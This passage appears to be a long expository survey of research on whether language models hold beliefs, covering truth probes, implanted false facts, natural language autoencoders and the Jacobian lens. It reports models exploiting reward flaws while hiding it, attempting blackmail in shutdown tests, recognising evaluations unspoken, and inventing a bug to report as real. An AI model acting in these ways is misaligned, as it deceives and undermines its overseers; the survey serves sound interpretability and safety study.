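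The reply works for ELIZA because ELIZA makes revealing mistakes. Block's machine makes none until the conversation outgrows its table, and predicting its behaviour from a table that size would be no easier than predicting it from the hypothesis that the machine has beliefs. It would therefore seem to qualify as a believer by Lederman and Mahowald's standards. An interpretationist can accept this, which few people will find plausible, or add a condition about how a believer produces its behaviour. Adding a condition means giving up the claim that only behaviour matters, but it leaves open how much we can learn from the behaviour of systems that someone could build.

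Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-word conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that copes with open-ended conversation has to work out most of its replies from something that many replies share. But language models are trained on a great deal of text, and some of their answers may be close to recitation. A correct answer to a famous puzzle is therefore weak evidence of belief, while consistent answers to twenty unexpected questions about Lu, whom the interpreter has just invented, are much better evidence.

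## Ascribing beliefs from internal representations

If Block's machine has no beliefs even though it talks like something that does, then having beliefs depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that we should ascribe a belief to a model only when one of its internal states functions as a belief. This is easier to check in language models than in people, because we can measure every activation, change it and observe the effects.

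### Why look inside

Researchers gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model, an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. The model completed it with "Mary". The researchers traced the computation and found that the model picks out the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Without this finding, we might have supposed the model believes that John is the giver and that people don't give things to themselves. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) concludes that the process looks more like mechanical pattern matching than thinking.

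An interpretationist can reply that more behaviour would have exposed the trick. If the sentence had also mentioned that Mary was thirsty, both names would have occurred twice and the rule would have left no name to output. But a tester has to think of that sentence, which is much easier for someone who already knows the rule.

Grzankowski adds that we trust behavioural tests on children and crows partly because we know that their brains resemble those of adult humans. We have no such background knowledge about language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also argue that we have less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but far better access to models' internals. They were writing about chatbots, and agents now provide much more behavioural evidence, which weakens their claim about behaviour but not their claim about access.

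Grzankowski uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account to explain which internal states matter. Suppose a brain state reliably occurs when fruit hangs overhead, and an animal that reaches up in that state gets fed. Through learning, the state comes to cause reaching *because* it occurs when fruit is there. On Dretske's account, it then represents fruit. A thermostat's metal strip also bends with the temperature and switches on the boiler, but it controls the boiler only because an engineer chose it for the job. Training a network is more like the animal's learning, since nobody chooses what each activation should indicate.

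### Propositional interpretability and thought logging

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should aim to explain AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes, and that finding concepts is not enough. If a tool shows only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even identifying a whole proposition doesn't show the model's attitude toward it. A model might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

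The long-term goal is thought logging, in which one system would take in the computational facts about another and list that system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests listing only the judgements that are active at the time, or the most significant attitudes.

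Such a log requires a theory of which states have which contents, which philosophers call a psychosemantic theory. Most theories draw on two principles: the information principle, that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, and the use principle, that what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has, so many theories now combine the two.

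Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of this kind and that one may not be possible. Existing methods also fall well short. To use a probe, researchers must choose a proposition in advance and know when it is true, so probing won't reveal a plan that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe an activation as a short list of features, can find things researchers didn't expect, but these are mostly concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than propositions. Neither method has an established way to tell goals from beliefs. A state's content may also depend on the system's surroundings, in which case researchers would need facts about the environment as well as the network to produce the log.

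### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet before we treat it as a belief. A toy model shows how a state could meet three and fail the fourth. The model answers yes-or-no questions about capitals and sums, and its activation has only two numbers. The first is +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. The second is +1 if the user seems to think the claim is true and −1 otherwise. The model's last layer answers "yes" whenever the second number is positive and ignores the first.

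| Standard | What it requires | The toy model's first number |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about claims the model should know | Right every time |
| Coherence | It respects logic and ignores changes of wording | Flips when "not" is added, stays the same under paraphrase |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | +1 means "true" for capitals and sums alike |
| Use | The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output | Changing it never changes an answer |

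A tester who tried this model only with well-informed users would not notice the failure, because the two numbers would always agree.

The standards come in degrees. Accuracy is close to the principle of charity, but Herrmann and Levinstein require true beliefs, while Lewis required the beliefs that someone with Karl's evidence would have. They admit that Lewis's version may be more appealing philosophically, but choose theirs because truth is easier to check. Uniformity is also partly for our convenience. A model that represented truth differently in each subject area might still have beliefs in some sense, but we would have trouble finding them.

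### Truth as the standard of correctness

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that a representation is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents something false but has made no mistake, unlike someone who falsely believes it.

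By this test, a model trained only to predict text probably has no beliefs. The purpose of its internal states is to help it predict the next token, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better. Later training can give the states a new purpose. If human raters reward truthful answers, training favours states that contribute to truthfulness, and those states can become beliefs. A camera feed, or training text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can reward only what they themselves think is true.

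This makes belief depend on history. If one network were trained for truthfulness and another with identical weights arose by chance, the two would behave identically, but on this view only the first could have beliefs. Someone predicting an agent's behavior can ignore that difference. It matters more to someone asking whether a false answer is the model's mistake or what its training was meant to produce.

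Hofweber and colleagues also define a credence for language models. Ask the model whether *p* is the case, and let *A* be the total probability it gives to all the ways of agreeing and *D* the total for all the ways of disagreeing. Then

credence in *p* = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

If a model assigns probability 0.54 to agreeing with a claim, 0.06 to disagreeing and 0.40 to evasive replies, its credence in the claim, ignoring the evasive replies, is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. This method is much simpler than Ramsey's, which uses gambles, but it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

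### Representations without settled goals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet the key conditions of each. Some theories, for instance, require the relations among internal states to mirror the relations among the things they represent. After seeing colour codes matched to names only for reds, GPT-3 could match codes to names for blues, so its internal states seem to capture how the colours relate to one another.

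Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. Coding agents make plans, test their work and try again when a plan fails, which looks like acting on beliefs and desires. But their goals come from a user's prompt, many start each session with no memory of the last, and small changes in wording can change what they do. Perhaps each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variety. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. If belief does require stable dispositions to act, finding a robust representation of a fact inside a model does not show that the model believes it.

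### How a truth probe works

Most attempts to find beliefs inside models have used truth probes. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model and record an activation, usually at the final full stop, where the model has had a chance to gather information from the whole sentence. They then fit a list of weights *w*, called the truth direction, so that the formula

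probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·(*h* − *m*)))

comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. Here *h* is the activation, *m* is the average activation, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the average activation is (2, 1), and the fitted weights are (2, 0). If a statement's activation is (3, 5), it differs from the average by (1, 4). The dot product with the weights is 2 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2, and the probability is about 0.88. For the activation (1, 5), the dot product is −2 and the probability is about 0.12. The second number does not affect the probability because its weight is zero.

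If the probe does well on new statements, the activations contain something that correlates with truth in that set of statements, but it may not be truth itself. Researchers have to use settled, unambiguous facts, which also tend to be widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that detected either of those properties would score just as well.

### From negation failures to two directions

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy for an early and influential probe, a classifier trained on activations, but their statements contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein recount testing the method on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the classifier on other negated sentences.

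Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes pairs of opposite answers and, without using truth labels, looks for a direction that gives each pair probabilities that add up to one and aren't both close to one half. Truth has this property, but so do many other features. In a consistent novel, for example, exactly one of each pair of opposite claims about the hero's home town is true in the story, so the method could find what is true in the novel. It could equally find what most Westerners believe. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument about such features. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method, too, was fragile when they negated sentences.

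In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for why probes can fail on negated statements. They found two directions in the activations. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but with true and false reversed for negated statements. A probe trained only on statements without negation can rely on either direction.

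Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that this picture depends on which layer is probed. They trained probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4, but on negated statements the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. A feature like "this city and this country go together" would produce that result, since it is present in "Paris is in France" and absent from "Paris is not in Australia", although both are true.

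By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that reverses true and false for negated statements accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the two directions as a stage in the model's processing.

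They also found that probes are most reliable when the model only has to recall a fact. Truth directions appeared later for arithmetic and for counting through a list of cities, and generalised less well when the model had to work out and store intermediate results. This is discouraging for attempts to probe whether an agent believes it is being tested, because the agent has to infer that from clues.

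### Truth across different situations

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested uniformity directly by training probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But on cases where the model changed its answer to suit a user, the AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

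The researchers built these cases by asking the model a science question, then asking it again with a note in which the user claimed relevant expertise and gave an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have come to believe the new answer, and then a truth probe would be right not to flag it. The low score could therefore reflect a poor probe or a mistaken label.

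A probe trained on all the situations together did well on all of them, so the activations do contain a general truth direction. But when Ying and colleagues pushed activations along general directions of this kind, the model performed slightly worse. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones. The general direction may therefore resemble the first number in the toy model, which is accurate across subjects but not used.

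### Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds

An activation can hold information that the system never uses. A probe may also compute something that the model does not. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and their probes recovered the contents of all 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this alone doesn't show that the model represents the board. The activations might record only the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and compute the board from those moves.

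To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations so that the probe classified a square as white instead of black, then let the model continue. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

A similar test for belief has to check that behaviour changes sensibly, since crude damage to an activation can also change an answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. The experimenter pushes the model's state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now picks the newspaper, which offers some protection, the state is probably guiding the choice as a belief would, whereas gibberish would show very little.

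Editing a model's internal representations may change its answers sensibly, but only in some contexts. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised visitors to fly to Rome to see it, but did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. The edit affected the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower, but a belief that the tower is in Rome should also affect its answers about Rome.

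### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Experimenters can also give a model a false belief and see how far it spreads. They then know what the model is supposed to believe, which they can't be sure of with facts it learned for itself. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried three ways of implanting 24 false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They stated the false fact in a persuasive prompt, edited the weights that seemed to store the true one, or trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the false fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

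Editing the weights worked poorly. Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. When a second model argued against a false fact over four turns, prompted models often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. This persistence is an imperfect sign of belief, because a believer should respond to good arguments.

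For most kinds of fact, a standard truth probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false in both sorts of model, so it did not show this difference. The prompted models may have had what Friedman and Duede call acceptance, which the probe could not distinguish from a more durable belief.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts by training the model on documents, then added 20 facts they had not implanted to make a set of 60. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of these and tested it on the one left out.

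| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

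Detection does not prove disbelief, because the probes may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which included more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The gravity case is better evidence of a shallow belief, because the model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to believe whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact in the tag before it, and then tested it on new facts. Their belief rate is the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training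 on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When users pushed back, the model held its new beliefs less firmly than models trained on documents about a single fact.

The low starting figure may understate how often the original model believed the tagged facts. When the model went along with a tagged fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from, and the measure counts that as a failure. But a person who explains that she read something in a briefing may still believe it. For the trained model, activations read with the Jacobian lens showed few signs that it was treating the tagged facts as false, which gives some support to the higher figures.

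Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag in its answer or chain of thought. This raised the belief rate on several tests. They warn that it also makes those tests harder to trust, because a model that has only learned not to mention the tag would score higher too.

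## Translating activations into sentences

An auditor who doesn't yet know which statements to test with a truth probe would be better off with a translation of the model's activations into ordinary sentences. But she would need a way to tell a good translation from a bad one.

### Translation by matching beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) counts two messages as translations of each other if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. The paper applies this test to pairs of small neural networks trained to play cooperative games in which the players send each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross a junction without colliding. Nobody is fluent in both English and the networks' code, so there are no bilingual texts to learn from, but people can play the same games and send each other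 messages in English.

They measure the difference between two sets of beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a listener should give to situation *x* after receiving the network's message, and *Q*(*x*) the probability after receiving an English one. Then

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

where Σ means adding up over all the situations. *D* is zero if the two messages lead to the same beliefs. The best translation is the English message with the smallest *D*, averaged over the contexts in which the messages are likely to occur.

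Suppose the other car is either at the junction or far away, and the network's message makes it 90% likely that the car is at the junction. The English message "I'm here" makes this 80% likely, and "wait for me" makes it 30% likely. For "I'm here", *D* is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. For "wait for me" it is about 0.79, so "I'm here" is the better translation.

We could instead match messages by the actions they lead to, but this can produce false translations. For example, suppose a game has a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The speaker has a word for each shape, while the listener has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. Translating "hexagon" as "many" is accurate but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. Translating it as "few" makes the listener think of the triangle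 and pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues prefer the accurate translation because they want people to understand the networks. They prove that a rational listener then loses at most √(2*D*) of the expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example *D* is about 0.69, so the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

In the driving game, a simulated human listener picked the sender's true situation out of two 57% of the time from translated messages, compared with 77% from messages sent by people. The researchers calculate beliefs from how often each sender uses each message in each situation, rather than looking for them inside the networks. A good match is therefore evidence that a message carries certain information, but not that either network believes it. The method also requires people to send messages in the same situations as the networks, and no person is in the same situation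 as the middle layers of a language model.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method tests a description of an activation by trying to rebuild the activation from it, and it doesn't need human counterparts. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

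The software takes an activation from a middle or late layer of the original model and puts it into the verbaliser's prompt, where a token's numbers would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor receives only these passages, not the original text or the activation, and estimates the activation from them.

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off ordinary text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. At this stage, they train the verbaliser to reproduce Claude's guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from those guesses.

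The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser generates several descriptions of each activation, and training reinforces those that give the reconstructor the smallest error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty for straying too far from the warm-start version helps keep the text readable.

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

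FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, then rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

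A high FVE does not guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. To check for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

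### Evidence from rhymes, rewards and Russian

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 adds a second line that ends in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. In this description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

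The push may have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. Another experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation and pushed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is evidence that the model used the information in the description. However, its preference for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

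An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible hint of the language. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found such examples in the training data.

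The descriptions contained real information, since they led the researchers to a fault they had not known about. They also suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, but this is less certain. The faulty examples would teach a model to predict when an answer will be in Russian, so a state that represented only the language of the coming reply would explain the behaviour just as well.

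Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scores models' answers, and to hide it. AI auditors with an autoencoder identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, while auditors with other tools did so in less than 3%. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so its output may reflect what that model already knew as well as the activations.

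### Unspoken evaluation awareness

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser's description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this unspoken evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found at least one description that referred to a test or benchmark.

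| Transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude for coding | 4% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

According to Anthropic, the model never voiced suspicion in the destructive-actions test. The 4% in the third row represents two of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations.

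These rates are useful for comparing kinds of transcript, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. A transcript counts as aware if the grader flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so a grader that flagged each description independently with a probability of 0.6% would count 26% of transcripts as aware. In the blackmail test, the rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

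The researchers also made changes that should make the model more or less suspicious. When they added an internal signal associated with testing to the activations, the measure rose in all six evaluations they tried, and when they subtracted the signal, it fell. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every case, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

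The descriptions therefore seem to carry information about whether the model is being tested, but it is less clear whether this amounts to a belief. For example, a description on SWE-bench could count as showing awareness of a test because it mentioned that the task matched the benchmark's format. A model could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it now.

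### Confabulation

Verbalisers often invent things. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another correctly identified the subject of a passage as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check descriptions against the original text, claims about theme were correct more often than claims about specific details, such as quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers look for themes and repetition and put little weight on single claims.

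In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

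One of their examples suggests how descriptions can be so inaccurate and still so useful. The source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was giving a person's real name, but it contained the invented names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of these surnames somewhat resemble Grizzell, which may have helped the reconstructor.

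Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. A shelf number can identify one book among thousands without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports Chalnev's finding that descriptions from a closely related method could pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder warm-started with implausible statements could reconstruct activations almost as well as a normal one.

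More training does not seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own and found that false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. It is also unclear how much the reconstructor favours true claims. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. But *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes an experiment in which the reconstructor relied mostly on named people and things, even though about 90% of the specifics were false.

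Training can also fail to reward true, informative statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Learning that it is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before. Lek and colleagues devised a training method that can reward such information, and false claims increased less with this method.

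The checkers compare a description with the text the model has read so far, so none of these figures is an error rate for reading a model's thoughts. The checkers would mark the rabbit as unsupported even if the model was planning that rhyme. Checking claims about plans or suspicions would require a record of what the model was thinking, which nobody has.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, another Anthropic team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which describes a method called the Jacobian lens. The method ranks the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. It does not use a language model to write the translation.

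A small change to an activation leads to changes in the top layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. On a single prompt, the table partly reflects what the model happens to be doing there, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts. For each layer they compute

*J* = average of ∂(top-layer activation at token *t*′) / ∂(this layer's activation at token *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

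and then apply it to an activation *h*:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

*J h* estimates what the activation contributes to the top layer, and norm rescales that estimate. The model's own table, *W*, converts a top-layer activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose that raising one number in the activation by 0.1 raises the later score for "spider" by 0.3 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another. The average effect is 2 per unit. If that number is 1.5 in a new activation, it adds 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the score for "spider", ignoring the rescaling.

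Each word has its own direction in the activations, so researchers can swap one concept for another without changing the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" ranks high on the lens's list although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

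Swapping the unspoken concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has. This is evidence against the explanation that the direction for "spider" simply overlaps with the direction for "8".

A single swap can also affect several tasks. After the researchers swapped France for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. This is stronger evidence of use than the rhyme edit, because the same change had appropriate effects on different questions.

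Some tasks were unaffected. In one experiment the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
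| Say whether the passage switches language partway through, when it does | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared on the lens's list at similar rates in all these tasks, so a word's presence on the list does not show that the model is using it for that task. The list can also omit information the model has. When a model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it must track each line's length, but the count appears on the list only if the task explicitly calls for it.

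Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across a range of layers. The most extensive removal left the model's scores on multiple-choice questions almost unchanged but reduced its accuracy on two-step reasoning to nearly zero. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold in its activations.

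The team used the same technique to test whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of the scenario with the engineer, and in 71% of them it wrote that it was in a test. After the team removed 28 directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it said so in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. This suggests that recognising the test helped keep the model from blackmail, although it still declined in most runs. But some of the 28 directions were for word fragments such as "fals" and "hypoth", so removing them may have weakened the model's understanding of falsehood or hypothetical cases more generally.

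### Access and belief

Gurnee and colleagues compare the contents that the lens picks out to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience. The theory holds that most of what the brain does is automatic, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, agree that the lens has found something similar in Claude. They also point out differences. For instance, loops between brain regions sustain the contents of the human workspace, while information in a transformer passes through the layers in one direction.

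Such wide availability is one mark of a belief, but a model can have content available without believing it. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the lens's list in several layers. The concept was available to the model, though it had not formed any new belief about oranges.

The lens also produces only a list of words. "Fake" appeared on the list while the model read the blackmail scenario, while it read search results that an auditor had invented, and while it invented a software bug to report as a real discovery. In the first two cases, the model seems to have recognised that something was fake, which could be a belief. In the third, it was making something fake, which looks more like an intention. Researchers could tell these cases apart only by reading the transcripts.

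The basic version of the lens also covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token. In a commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of twenty-two, which many models write as two separate digits. He reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and expects the lens to be useful mostly for suggesting hypotheses, with some false positives and missed concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes how to score longer phrases by deriving a direction from each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation. A high score for a phrase such as "safety test" still doesn't show whether the model thinks it is in one.

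These methods come closest to identifying a belief in the case of evaluation awareness. The autoencoder measure tended to fall when researchers made prompts more realistic, as a belief about being tested should. Using the lens to remove related directions changed the model's behaviour. But the autoencoder results come from Opus 4.6 and the blackmail results from Sonnet 4.5, so they do not show that any single internal state both responds to evidence and guides behaviour.

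## How scripts and ciphers are deciphered, and how readings have gone wrong

Nobody can look up the correct translation of an activation, so we need another way to tell a good reading from a bad one. Scholars of lost scripts and codebreakers have long had the same problem. Both have seen confident readings turn out to be worthless, and they have developed tests to catch such readings. One approach to opaque encodings is to borrow these tests, treating an encoding as an undeciphered text and accepting a reading only if it passes tests that other people can repeat.

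### Linear B before anyone could read it

In 1900 the British archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging at Knossos in Crete, where he found thousands of clay tablets and fragments in a script he called Linear B. In 1939 Carl Blegen, an American archaeologist, found about 600 more at Pylos on the Greek mainland. Nobody knew what language the scribes had used, and no tablet had a translation beside it like the Greek one on the Rosetta Stone. Chadwick writes in *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1970) that scholars usually thought such a script could not be deciphered without a translation.

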